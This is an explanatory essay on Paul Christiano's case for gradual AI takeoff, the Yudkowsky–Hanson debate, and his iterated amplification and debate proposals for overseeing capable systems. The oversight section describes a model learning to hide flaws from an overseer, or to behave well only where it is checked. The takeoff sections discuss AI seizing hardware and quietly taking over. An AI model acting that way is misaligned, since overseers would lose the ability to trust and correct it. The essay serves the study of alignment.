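# Paul Christiano's case for gradual AI takeoff and the iterated amplification proposals

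## What do "takeoff" and "oversight" mean in this debate?

*Takeoff*, a subject for forecasters, is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. *Oversight* is the work of judging what an AI system does and using those judgements to train it. This is a practical problem for the people who build the systems, and it gets harder as the systems become more capable than the people judging them.

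Paul Christiano, an American AI researcher at Berkeley and then OpenAI, argued between about 2014 and 2019 that takeoff would be gradual. In the same years, he designed several ways for people to oversee systems more capable than themselves. How much did those designs depend on his forecast, and would they still work if it turned out to be wrong?

### Two pictures of takeoff

People who expect a *gradual* takeoff think that, at every stage, slightly weaker AI systems already have almost as much effect on the world as the ones that follow them. By the time anyone builds a system that can run a large company without help, clumsier systems will have been doing most of that work in many places for a while, with visible effects on the economy. People who expect an *abrupt* takeoff think that one system or project will become far more capable than anything before it. Until then, they expect AI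 to be a useful technology in a world that otherwise looks familiar. Soon afterwards, whoever controls the new system (or the system itself, if nobody does) may have more power than everybody else.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts from late 2008 in which the two men developed the familiar versions of these positions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, expected an AI to improve its own design until it was far smarter than anything else. According to a passage in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he thought this would take weeks or hours. Robin Hanson, an economist, expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies and the change has no exact date.

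Christiano took the gradual side, and *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) states it as a testable prediction. As Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) reproduce it in a later exchange about the essay, the prediction is that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. World output has lately taken about 25 years to double, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The four-year doubling must finish first because any growing economy that doubles in one year has also doubled over the four years around it, so without this condition the prediction would be trivially true.

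### Speed, smoothness and who is ahead

Christiano's essay opens by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group, which he labels "fast takeoff", with a continuous acceleration that many people share in. That contrast combines at least three questions. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, separates them as speed, continuity and polarity, and the answer to one need not determine the answers to the others.

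Speed refers to calendar time. A gradual takeoff can be very fast, so the common label "slow takeoff" misleads people who take it to mean generations of leisurely adjustment. According to the textbook chapter, Christiano describes a gradual takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

*Continuity* is a matter of whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps. A little mathematics from the 2008 exchange shows why this differs from speed. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compared two kinds of growth. If a constant effort goes into improving something, capability y might grow in a straight line:

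y = m·t

If the thing that improves is also the thing doing the improving, the rate of growth depends on the level already reached:

dy/dt = m·y, which gives y = e^(m·t)

This second curve grows like compound interest and is smooth for every value of m. Capability doubles every 0.69/m units of time, which could mean every decade or every few hours, because the equation does not specify m. Self-improvement of this kind therefore affects how fast capability grows but does not by itself produce a jump.

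Yudkowsky argued, without relying on that equation, that a self-improving system would almost certainly either stall or explode, because only an improbably exact rate of diminishing returns would keep the process on a human timescale. He had other arguments for jumps. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains but very different abilities, which he said lightly suggested that a few final changes to a design can turn a mediocre mind into a formidable one. He also pointed out that an AI might take over poorly defended computers across the internet and gain thousands of times more hardware within minutes.

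Gradual takeoff is defined by AI's effects because smooth progress in the technology may not produce smooth changes in the world. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky granted that every invention has precursors. An hour before the first nuclear pile in Chicago went critical, there was a pile that was almost critical. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, though none that flew somewhat slower than the Flyer. But he argued that a precursor can contain nearly all of the technology and have almost none of the effect. He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone more or less at once, with no four-year doubling beforehand. Both sides can accept that a slightly worse machine will exist first, but they dispute whether it will matter almost as much.

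Hanson cared most about *polarity*, whether one project pulls far ahead of the others. He opened the 2008 exchange with an imaginary firm called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges when it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, whose team worked for years on tools for making better tools and in 1968 demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He added that shared standards and information leaks keep competitors close together, while the best competitor can get further ahead when a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices.

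Hanson still did not think growth was steady. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he counted three times when the world's capacity to grow rose suddenly and permanently: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. He argued that a larger share of those involved gained each time. So a sudden change in the world's growth rate need not produce a single winner.

A project can also pull far ahead without a sudden jump in capability, if progress is fast enough. Suppose capability doubles every month along a smooth curve, and one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. Its systems are then 64 times as capable, on whatever scale capability is being measured. If capability doubled once a year, the same six months would give a lead of about 40%.

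### Why human judgement runs out

In the basic method for training an AI system on human judgement, the model produces an answer, a person scores it, and a training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The person who scores the answer is the *overseer*, even if they use AI help to judge it, because the term refers to the source of the training signal.

Suppose a model has to summarise a two-page news article in three sentences. The overseer can read the article and the summary in a few minutes, and she notices if the summary says the wrong company went bankrupt. She will make some mistakes, but a high score from her is good evidence of a good summary, so the model gets better at summarising as its scores go up.

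Now suppose the task is a 300-page design for the control system of a chemical plant. The overseer can tell whether the writing is clear and whether the diagrams match their captions, but not whether a safety valve on page 212 will fail under a combination of pressures that the part of the design on page 40 makes possible. She will give the same score to two designs that differ only in that valve.

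Nothing in the training then moves the model towards safe valves. Her scores go up for a confident tone, a tidy layout and an absence of worrying caveats, which is worse than if they carried no information at all. A design that mentions an unsolved problem scores lower than one that omits it. Over many rounds, the training favours designs that look sound to this particular overseer, and as the model gets better at producing them, her scores become less informative about the plant.

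This can happen even if the machine has no hostile intent. Hostile intent could also go undetected, because a system that behaved well wherever she could check and pursued its own aims elsewhere would score the same as an honest one.

The obvious remedies help only partly. Engineers could build the plant and see whether it works, but each test would take five years, and training needs thousands of verdicts. If the design were dangerous, they might not find out until the plant exploded. The company could instead replace the overseer with a chemical engineer, which would help until the model produced designs that no chemical engineer could follow. That is exactly the situation that people worried about advanced AI have in mind.

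The *capability gap* is how much more capable the supervised model is than its overseer. Oversight can work despite a gap because judging is often easier than doing. Many people, for example, can check a completed sudoku that they could not have solved. Oversight fails when the gap is so wide that the overseer can't judge the model's work either. The people running the training can narrow the gap by holding the model back, which reduces its performance, or by making the overseer more capable. Christiano's proposals take the second approach, most directly in iterated amplification, where the overseer consults many copies of the current model.

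### A forecast and a choice

How gradually AI improves (takeoff) and whether people can supervise it (oversight) are separate questions. If AI improves gradually, each new model is only a little more capable than the last, but it doesn't follow that people can use the last one to help supervise the next.

*Gradual progress in the world* is a forecast about all AI developers, their customers and the economy around them, and no single developer controls the outcome. The forecast could turn out false, and even Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

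*Small steps in training* describes a training scheme in which each new model is only somewhat more capable than the system that supervises it. Whoever runs the training chooses the size of the steps.

Either can occur without the other. For example, a dozen companies could release steadily better models while economic growth picks up year by year, and Christiano's four-year doubling could happen as he predicts. One company then trains a model that is far better at chemical engineering than any person, using scores from people who work without AI help. Takeoff is gradual, but the capability gap in that training run is enormous. Weaker models that could have helped the overseers are widely available, but the company does not use them.

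A secret project could also leave everybody else far behind within six months. To outsiders, this would be about as abrupt as a takeoff can be, but the project may have trained forty models in succession and used each to help supervise the next.

The forecast still affects the choice in at least two ways. First, small steps may take extra time and money, and a rival who skips them may finish first, so a developer's freedom to take them depends partly on how close the competition is. Second, and more fundamentally, developers choose the data, computing power and length of a training run, but they don't directly choose the capability that results. If Yudkowsky was right that a few final changes can turn a mediocre design into a formidable one, a developer could add a little computing power, intending a small step, and get a large one.

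## In what order did the takeoff case and the oversight proposals appear?

Christiano recommended small steps in training more than three years before he published his case for gradual takeoff. He did so in an essay of 1 December 2014 about what he called *approval-directed agents*. He proposed a machine that estimates how highly a particular person would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Most people who worried about advanced AI at the time instead pictured a machine pursuing a goal, and asked how to give it the right one.

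Such a machine is limited by the person's judgement, so he suggested starting with simple agents and overseers and making both more capable in parallel. He wanted to do this gradually because people can predict the effects of a small change more easily than those of a large one, and because their existing AI assistants can help with the next change. Both reasons concern how to run a project rather than how AI will develop in the rest of the world.

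### The Berkeley years

In 2015 Christiano, then a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote posts on what he called *scalable AI control*. By "control" he meant getting AI systems to do what people want, to the best of the systems' abilities. *Scalable AI control*, one of these posts, copied to the explanatory-article site Arbital, defines the aim more exactly as minimising the gap between how well AI systems can contribute to human values and how well they can pursue other values. He did not think there was such a gap yet, so the question was whether a method would prevent one as AI improved.

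In 2016 Christiano published the core of what became iterated amplification. ALBA was an explicit scheme for training a series of AI systems, each with help from the one before, and "Capability amplification" covered the step that makes an overseer more capable. On 19 November he published an essay on *prosaic AGI*, meaning general AI built from known methods with no new insight into how intelligence works. He thought prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

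In *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides from January 2017, Christiano (2017) reduced the programme to taking whatever AI system works best, which he called the benchmark, listing its ingredients, and using them to build an aligned counterpart that is nearly as efficient. The recipe has to keep working as the ingredients improve. "Directions and desiderata", a post from the same year, set out lines of research and the conditions a solution should meet.

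### OpenAI, and the essay on takeoff

According to the podcaster Daniel Filan, Christiano finished his PhD in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team that worked on aligning language models. In *AMA*, where he answered readers' questions in the spring of 2021, Christiano named two candidates for the work he was proudest of. One, from his time at OpenAI, was making reinforcement learning from human feedback, the basic method of training a model on people's scores, more practical and getting colleagues excited about it. The other was the theoretical work that began with approval-directed agents.

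Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* on 24 February 2018, when he had been at OpenAI for about a year or less. He posted it on The Sideways View, his blog for general topics, and kept a separate blog for his alignment research. But he also announced it to alignment researchers in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short companion post on the AI Alignment Forum. There he said that many people in AI safety strongly disagreed with him and that he didn't feel he understood their view.

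The oversight work reached a wider audience in the same year, largely through other people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, summarised it in "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", which gave the scheme its usual abbreviation, IDA. She had finished the summary by 16 March 2018, when a critic at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley group where Yudkowsky worked, drew on it and on ALBA to write an assessment of Christiano's approach. MIRI (2018) published the assessment on 19 May with Christiano's replies.

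The debate paper followed in May. Christiano wrote it with his OpenAI colleagues Geoffrey Irving, who was first author, and Dario Amodei, who later led Anthropic. The amplification paper, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), came in October and reported the first experiments with the method, on small algorithmic problems. Outside OpenAI, the research non-profit Ought, on whose board Christiano sat, studied whether people can answer hard questions by dividing them into easier ones, an assumption behind amplification.

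By the summer of 2019, work on debate and amplification had nearly merged. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, a podcast interview of 5 August (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Christiano said that one sub-team at OpenAI worked on both. He described a theoretical argument that the two techniques should be very similar, and said that people who had started with either one were now running experiments that looked like the other's. The team had spent much of the previous year on larger language models and the software around them, because it needed models that could follow some of the reasoning people use to answer questions.

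Christiano left OpenAI a few months before the 2021 question session and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that year. He mainly wanted to return to theory, and said he would probably have left sooner if Irving's departure had not left him managing the alignment team. Several colleagues he often talked to had also left. He did not cite a change in his forecast as a reason for the move. He planned to hire perhaps two researchers in ARC's first year, most likely people who wanted to work on the same kind of theory.

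### What the dates rule out

Christiano described iterated amplification before he published *Takeoff speeds*, so that essay cannot be the scheme's written source. ALBA, "Capability amplification" and the essay on prosaic AGI all date from 2016, and the last of them appeared fifteen months before *Takeoff speeds*. The amplification paper came out eight months after *Takeoff speeds*, but it tested a scheme Christiano had already described.

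Debate is a harder case because the paper came out less than three months after the essay. Work on it had almost certainly begun before the essay appeared, and Christiano had been writing since 2014 about the problem it addresses, which is that a person may be unable to judge an AI's work unaided. But the dates alone can't show what Irving and his co-authors had in mind.

Christiano has said that his theory developed from approval-directed agents and *informed oversight* (making sure the agent isn't acting on information hidden from its overseer) to iterated amplification, then to a clear picture of amplification's limits, and from there to the project he took to ARC. He does not include the takeoff forecast among these steps. He said some of the steps were very hard for him at the time, though nearly all of them felt obvious afterwards.

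The order of publication doesn't settle which idea he had first. People often hold a view for years before they write an essay about it, and Christiano admitted to a big gap between what he had written up and what he would have liked to. In the August 2019 interview, Wiblin asked whether he had changed his mind about safety research or about how advances in AI would play out. Christiano replied that five years earlier his view had been "bouncing around a ton" every year, that three years earlier it was changing a little, and that it had changed even less over the past year. By that account, his opinions were changing most around 2014, when he wrote about approval-directed agents, and much less by 2016. He could easily have expected a gradual takeoff well before February 2018.

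### Earlier signs of the forecast

Christiano (2014) published *Three impacts of machine intelligence* three months before the essay on approval-directed agents. In it, he predicted that AI would speed up economic growth, probably by a factor of ten or more. According to a catalogue summary of the post, he also predicted that wages would fall, probably to very low levels, and that human values would no longer be the only ones shaping the future.

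The 2014 post's forecast that growth will accelerate by a factor of "ten or more" is compatible with both gradual and abrupt takeoff. If the world economy grows at 3% a year, ten times that rate is 30%, at which output doubles in about 2.6 years. An economy that settled there would complete a four-year doubling without ever doubling in one year, so it would count as gradual on Christiano's later test. A jump from 3% straight to 100% would also fit the forecast, but it would count as abrupt. Both the 2014 post and the 2018 essay measure AI's effects by economic growth.

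He came closer to the subject in an online discussion of ALBA, where another participant raised the possibility of a *singleton*, a single power that controls the world. Christiano thought one was likely eventually, probably soon after wages fell below what people need to live on, because he expected political change to accelerate along with technology. But he took no position on whether a singleton or many separate actors would use his methods. The control problem seemed to him essentially the same in either case, and he did not want to rely on a singleton to solve it.

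Christiano thus said directly that the methods did not depend on whether one project pulls far ahead. Someone then asked whether he was equally indifferent between a hard and a slow takeoff, provided there was enough time beforehand to work out the theory. The thread contains no answer from him, which would have been the most useful single piece of evidence on the matter.

Before 2018, Christiano came closest to joining the two subjects in writing in his essay on prosaic AGI. He described a world in which nobody knows how to align powerful systems, so everyone agrees to use only deliberately weakened ones, and anyone who breaks the agreement gains an advantage. He wrote that this world would be especially risky if progress were "surprisingly rapid" or if there were a large *hardware overhang*, meaning a stock of computing power that new AI software could put to use all at once. So he already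 regarded very rapid progress as unexpected. He raised it as a danger, and therefore as a reason to work out alignment methods in advance, but did not say that his own methods needed progress to be slow.

MIRI's research agenda from the same year is evidence that someone could care about oversight without sharing Christiano's forecast. Taylor et al. (2016) surveyed eight areas of alignment research, and one of the open questions was how to train AI systems to take actions that overseers can meaningfully assess. Yudkowsky disagreed with Christiano about takeoff, but he co-wrote this paper, which posed a problem closely related to Christiano's. Interest in similar problems did not imply agreement on a solution, and Christiano noted that several MIRI researchers thought it probably infeasible to align prosaic AGI at all.

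### Did one idea lead to the other?

If the forecast shaped the designs, Christiano must have held it, at least loosely, by the end of 2014. His own description of that period makes this possible but doesn't make it likely. The best evidence is the tone of his essay on approval-directed agents. He expected people to notice a badly specified overseer quickly, and thought they could fix some failures by trial and error. That fits a gradual takeoff, in which people can observe each version of AI before the next arrives, because trial and error is no use if they can't recover from the first serious mistake. But the essay gives a different reason for his optimism. An agent that only does what a person would approve of has no motive to hide its faults, so its mistakes would be easy to fix whatever the pace of AI progress.

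The oversight proposals may instead have influenced the takeoff case. After three years of work on schemes in which AI improves a little at a time, Christiano might have found gradual progress easier to believe in. The order of publication fits this explanation, but I know of no passage where he reasons this way, and he said he wrote the essay because he disagreed with other people in AI safety about what happens before anyone builds powerful AI. In 2021 he still gave a fast takeoff a probability of "maybe 25%", by the same test of doubling times, and warned that he was making up such numbers on the spot. If he had needed takeoff to be gradual, he might have been more confident that it would be, though this is weak evidence about his motives.

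A common source is more plausible than either, at least for the work from 2016 onwards. In one discussion from this period, Christiano described AI research as a continuing search for better kinds of neural network and better training algorithms, run on ever larger hardware. He wanted a recipe for turning the intermediate products of this search into a safe and competitive system, with effort that grew more slowly than the effort put into the search. He hoped to handle one technique, then another, then the two combined. This view of AI research could easily lead someone to expect each AI system to be a modest improvement on the last. In the discussion of ALBA, one commenter also wrote that AI research had turned out to be more incremental and predictable than people in their circle used to think.

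Christiano's 2014 essay doesn't fit this explanation well. In it, he said that he obviously didn't know what a sophisticated AI would look like, and he considered several possibilities, including a system that could only assess precise mathematical statements. He also thought it would be difficult to get approval-directed agents through *black-box search*, in which a program tries many possible agents and keeps those that behave intelligently, without anyone understanding how they work inside. Modern machine learning is similar in many ways. He later added a note withdrawing this conclusion. He now thought one could probably build such agents with black-box search or with gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, and he hoped to publish a clear account of the work by the end of 2016.

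So Christiano had the idea of improving overseer and agent together before he settled on machine learning as the thing to oversee. A shared picture of machine learning as incremental can explain why the 2016 proposals used repeated rounds of training, and perhaps the takeoff essay as well, but it can't explain the origin of the proposals.

An earlier change of mind may have influenced both the takeoff case and the oversight proposals. In the August 2019 interview, Christiano said that six years earlier he had believed an AI would need to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. He had since come to think that a system could be good enough if it respected people's short-term preferences, because they would still be able to correct its course. Someone who holds this view will look for training schemes that people can adjust as they go, and may also be readier to imagine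 a future that leaves them time to do so. This connection is conjecture, and Christiano did not offer it as an explanation of his forecast.

By 2021 Christiano was treating the pace of change as a question for alignment research. When a reader asked what divided people in the field, he gave the three things that first came to mind. One was how much time there would be to adapt gradually as AI systems improve, and how fast people could adapt.

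## Why did Christiano expect gradual takeoff?

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano wrote that people will use powerful AI to develop better AI, and that runaway growth, usually called an *intelligence explosion*, will follow. His disagreement with Yudkowsky was about the years before anyone built a *superintelligent* system, meaning one far more capable than any person.

Christiano concluded that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI starts to have large effects sooner. In a September 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section, first objecting to this framing. He pointed out that the date of superintelligence isn't fixed. If a long series of weaker systems has to come first, their effects may arrive earlier relative to superintelligence but later relative to today. The objection is fair, because Christiano's forecast is about the order of events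 and gives no dates.

### The test in growth rates

Besides a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, Christiano expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. If output doubles in n years at a constant growth rate g, then

(1 + g)^n = 2, which gives g = 2^(1/n) − 1

| Time to double | Growth per year |
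|---|---|
| 23.4 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

An economy can pass the four-year test and still change very quickly. Suppose growth is 3% one year and then 8%, 15%, 25% and 40% over the next four. Output multiplies by 1.08 × 1.15 × 1.25 × 1.40 = 2.17 in those four years, so it could double again in the fifth without contradicting Christiano's prediction. The economy would then have gone from ordinary growth to doubling in a single year in only five years. But if growth is 3%, 4%, 6% and 10% in the four years before the one in which output doubles, the economy has grown by only 25% beforehand, and the prediction fails.

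Christiano gave an abrupt takeoff a one in three chance, and forecasters on the website Metaculus were about as unsure. They put the probability that the four-year doubling would come first at 69%, down about 4% after the debate with Yudkowsky.

### A worse version comes first

Christiano's central argument has two premises. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would also transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power.

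Christiano defended the second premise by appealing to the profit motive. Suppose a project can raise enough money to train a system that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train a system that would only transform it, and then made enormous profits for six months. A rival could also use the weaker system to gain a military advantage first. Christiano therefore expected someone to exploit any large gap in the sequence of useful systems. In the 2021 exchange, he applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. If a final prototype could explode in a day, a system that could explode in a month would have existed years earlier and exploded first.

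He also thought history was on his side, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Yudkowsky challenged the second premise by arguing that a precursor can have nearly all of the technology and almost none of the effect. He asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also knew of no cryptocurrency that used most of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions.

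These examples weaken Christiano's case less than they seem to, because he was forecasting the total effect of AI, regardless of who sells it. Where one company or currency attracts most of the users, a near-copy may earn almost nothing while the industry as a whole grows steadily. Yudkowsky granted that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to a breakthrough, but he thought this hardly mattered if everyone still died at the end.

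Yudkowsky's better objection was about what investors know. He thought Christiano had assumed that no *secrets* would remain about AI. The term comes from the investor Peter Thiel, who has argued that innovation depends on facts that somebody could discover but that few people yet believe. If no secrets remain, someone must already have spent heavily on every path to powerful systems; otherwise, a small group could find a neglected path and leap ahead. People spent a great deal on transport before the Wright brothers flew, and on military research before the atomic bomb, but very little of that money went into the designs that mattered. Similarly, a trillion dollars could go into AI research while the decisive system came from a cheap prototype outside the main line of work.

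Christiano agreed that neglected problems are easier to improve on suddenly. For example, he thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that overtook the best human Go players, seemed like a jump because a large lab had taken up a problem that individual programmers had worked on before. He didn't expect general AI to be neglected. In 2021 he put spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending leapt from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

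The rest of Yudkowsky's case against the second premise concerned thresholds outside the technology. A system's incentives can change abruptly, for instance once it expects to be able to hide its actions completely. Regulation can also create a threshold. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and an AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time, because the delay comes from getting permission to sell the vaccine. Christiano replied by listing things he expected AI to improve anyway, including solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment, and thought it improbable that every country would refuse to build them.

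### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano considered the comparison between chimpanzees and humans the best argument against his view. According to the essay on Astral Codex Ten, the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second produced mathematics and spaceships. That second step took about 7 million of the roughly 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same share of AI's history from the mid-1950s to 2021 is about one year. The comparison is very forced, as the essay says, but if AI did follow the same pattern, a chimpanzee-level system that could not double the economy would come just a year before a human-level one.

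In reply, Christiano pointed out that evolution was selecting chimpanzees for survival and reproduction in forests, where engineering ability is of little use, rather than for technology or science. So it isn't surprising if fairly simple changes would make a chimpanzee much better at engineering. He added that features of human technology also often change rapidly when nobody is trying to improve them. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful, so he expected usefulness to rise more steadily.

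The essay on Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes better and better products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it hires salespeople, its sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that was paying attention to profit would never have missed such an easy gain for so long.

Yudkowsky replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build nuclear power stations either. It selected humans for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains could also master nuclear physics. Since evolution can add only a few genes at a time, he argued, some small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must unlock many abilities at once. AI developers may take a different route, but such designs still exist, and someone could come across one.

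Christiano's reply weakens the analogy but doesn't show that AI progress will be smooth. By his own reasoning, sudden gains are most likely in features that nobody is optimising. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to predict text, and most of what excited people about it was a by-product of this kind. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom the same essay quotes, noted that text-prediction scores had improved but that nobody could tell in advance which score would make a model useful.

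Christiano kept his view and said he was happy to predict gradual change in the money people pay for AI, the jobs it does, or its results on any benchmark then in use. He invited Yudkowsky to suggest a better measure.

### Missing insights

Christiano doubted that AI would be disappointing until somebody had a missing insight that general intelligence depended on. He thought this pattern was uncommon in the history of technology and that past AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights. He also doubted that takeoff would be sudden once AI crossed a *universality threshold*, the point at which a system could, given enough time, go on learning until it was arbitrarily capable. He reasoned that if universality is very useful, developers would accept higher costs or lower speeds to get it early, so the first universal systems would be weak. He suspected that people could already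 build such systems in 2018 and didn't bother because they would be very slow.

Yudkowsky responded with the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He argued that it had done far better than people in the field expected by combining many ideas that nobody else knew how to put together. He also cited the *transformer*, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Christiano thought the transformer was a significant improvement but not a huge jump compared with the gains people were already getting from larger models.

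Yudkowsky found it "very plausibly true" that generality will first appear in a weak form, but he objected to the timing. Once a weak general system exists, somebody can give it a hundred times as much computing power. For the four-year doubling to come first, some kind of AI must be broad enough to double the world economy without leading anyone, for four years, to something broad enough to end it. He thought Christiano had argued for weak early generality but had merely assumed the four years.

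The most important gap in Christiano's essay concerns the speed of deployment. The argument from profit shows that people will want to deploy weaker systems, but the test also requires deployment to be fast compared with further research. Christiano thought that current AI was slow to deploy, that powerful AI would be quick to deploy, and that the systems in between would take an intermediate time. Yudkowsky thought regulators and cautious institutions caused most of the delay, so better AI would hardly reduce it until the AI was good enough to bypass them.

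### Self-improvement

Yudkowsky's best-known argument was that an AI able to improve itself would quickly surpass everything else. Christiano answered that AIs that are mediocre at improving themselves will come before AIs that are great at it. He expected that AI would at some point double the speed of AI research as a whole. The next doubling might take another six months, the one after that three months, and so on.

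If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the intervals add up to a fixed total. Starting from a doubling that takes a year, 12 + 6 + 3 + … comes to 24 months. A curve with this property is *hyperbolic*, and Christiano thought the world economy was already on one:

dy/dt = k·y², which gives y = 1/(k·(T − t))

T is the date at which the curve would reach infinity. A real economy will run into physical limits before then, so the equation describes only the growth leading up to them. Each doubling takes half of the time left before T. The four-year doubling therefore runs from eight to four years before T, and the first one-year doubling begins two years before T. Because the four-year doubling finishes before the one-year doubling begins, hyperbolic growth passes Christiano's test even though it is explosive.

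Yudkowsky thought feedback loops did not behave this way. In a nuclear reactor, each fission triggers an average number of further fissions. If this number is 0.999, a burst of 1,000 fissions dies out within 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001, the burst grows to about 22 million over the same period. A 0.2% difference can therefore completely change a reactor's behavior, and he expected the mediocre self-improver to precede the great one by perhaps a month, or an hour.

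The essay on Astral Codex Ten argues that the reactor is a poor model for research in one respect. A chain reaction dies out because neutrons escape, but research has no obvious equivalent, because improvements last. The essay treats research as a product of human and AI labour. Before AI can do without human help, it will need only a thousandth of an hour of that help per breakthrough, so the final step to full automation changes little. Some laboratories already have interns who do much of the work and still need the professor. This counts against a reply Yudkowsky could make, that no system can do two-thirds of groundbreaking research unless it can do all of it.

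In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced these ratings, so the exact figures deserve some suspicion, but they still suggest that Christiano was right to expect a period of partial automation. However, the share rose from almost none to about a quarter in only six months, and the figures don't show how long the rest will take.

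Christiano allowed for an exception. He thought an abrupt takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, later turned this picture into an economic model. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes his January 2023 forecast that AI would go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years. He expected superintelligence within another year. He forecast these speeds partly because training a system takes much more computing power than running it. By one of his rough estimates, a developer that had just trained a human-level system could run 100 million copies of it on software research.

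The result depends on how much slow steps, such as building chip factories, delay everything else, and the explosion disappears under Davidson's conservative settings. Even a smooth takeoff offers little reassurance. Davidson's percentages refer to jobs that AI could do in principle, so if companies take a few years to adopt it, his continuous takeoff could easily fail Christiano's test.

### Is output the right thing to measure?

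World output is so large that a fast-growing part of it can go unnoticed until very late. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this point by dividing the economy into the part that AI drives and everything else. AI may develop slowly as a technology and still have no major effect on output until it is almost transformative.

Suppose the AI sector starts at a thousandth the size of the rest of the economy and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. Total output grows by only 38% over the first four years, then by 58% in the fifth year and 142% in the sixth. The first one-year doubling begins about halfway through the fifth year, when output is only about two-thirds higher than it was four years earlier. So this economy fails the test, even though its AI sector grew at a constant rate.

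In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, made a more basic criticism. He thought forecasters should care most about the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. The AI abilities that bring it about may differ from those that speed up growth, and abilities differ in how long they take to have an effect. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it might still be worth the price to a political faction that used it as a secret adviser.

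Kokotajlo noted that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Christiano had compared gradual takeoff to a much faster Industrial Revolution. On Kokotajlo's reading of history, the equivalent of the colonial conquests in an AI takeoff would come before the growth. In a comment on the post, Matthew Barnett added that major new technologies can reduce output at first, because businesses have to reorganise before they benefit.

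Kokotajlo proposed defining a gradual takeoff by the conditions leading up to the point of no return: whether there are smaller failures that people can learn from, whether many people are worried, whether the world is already strange, whether the AI systems in use are varied, and whether several projects are close to the front. Either these conditions or gradual economic growth can occur without the other. For example, a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought might quietly outmanoeuvre its opponents and take over, while the economy accelerates gradually for years afterwards. Economic output would then meet the test for a gradual takeoff even though the takeover had been abrupt.

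He claimed only that the point of no return might reasonably come first, not that it must. He reports that Christiano remained unconvinced when they discussed it, and still expected growth to accelerate first. Christiano reasoned that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies can deploy each one and speed up the economy before a substantially better version exists. The criticism doesn't refute Christiano's underlying argument, since weaker systems could still have enormous effects before stronger ones exist. But those effects might be political or military, and economists might not see them in time.

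### The record to late 2026

On broad measures of ability, AI has improved fairly smoothly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. According to its "AI capabilities progress has sped up" (undated) and "GPT-6 Astra" (September 2026), the best score rose from 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 with o1 in December 2024, 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The rate of improvement rose by about 90% in the spring of 2024, to around 15 points a year, and was about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra.

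Christiano would expect roughly this pattern of smooth progress with one change of pace. But averaging many benchmarks evens out jumps on any one of them, and nobody knows the economic value of a point on the index. Yudkowsky also said in advance that someone would be able to find smooth trend lines underneath even the end of the world. The index is therefore good evidence against sudden leaps in general ability so far, but weak evidence about whether the effects of that ability will be smooth.

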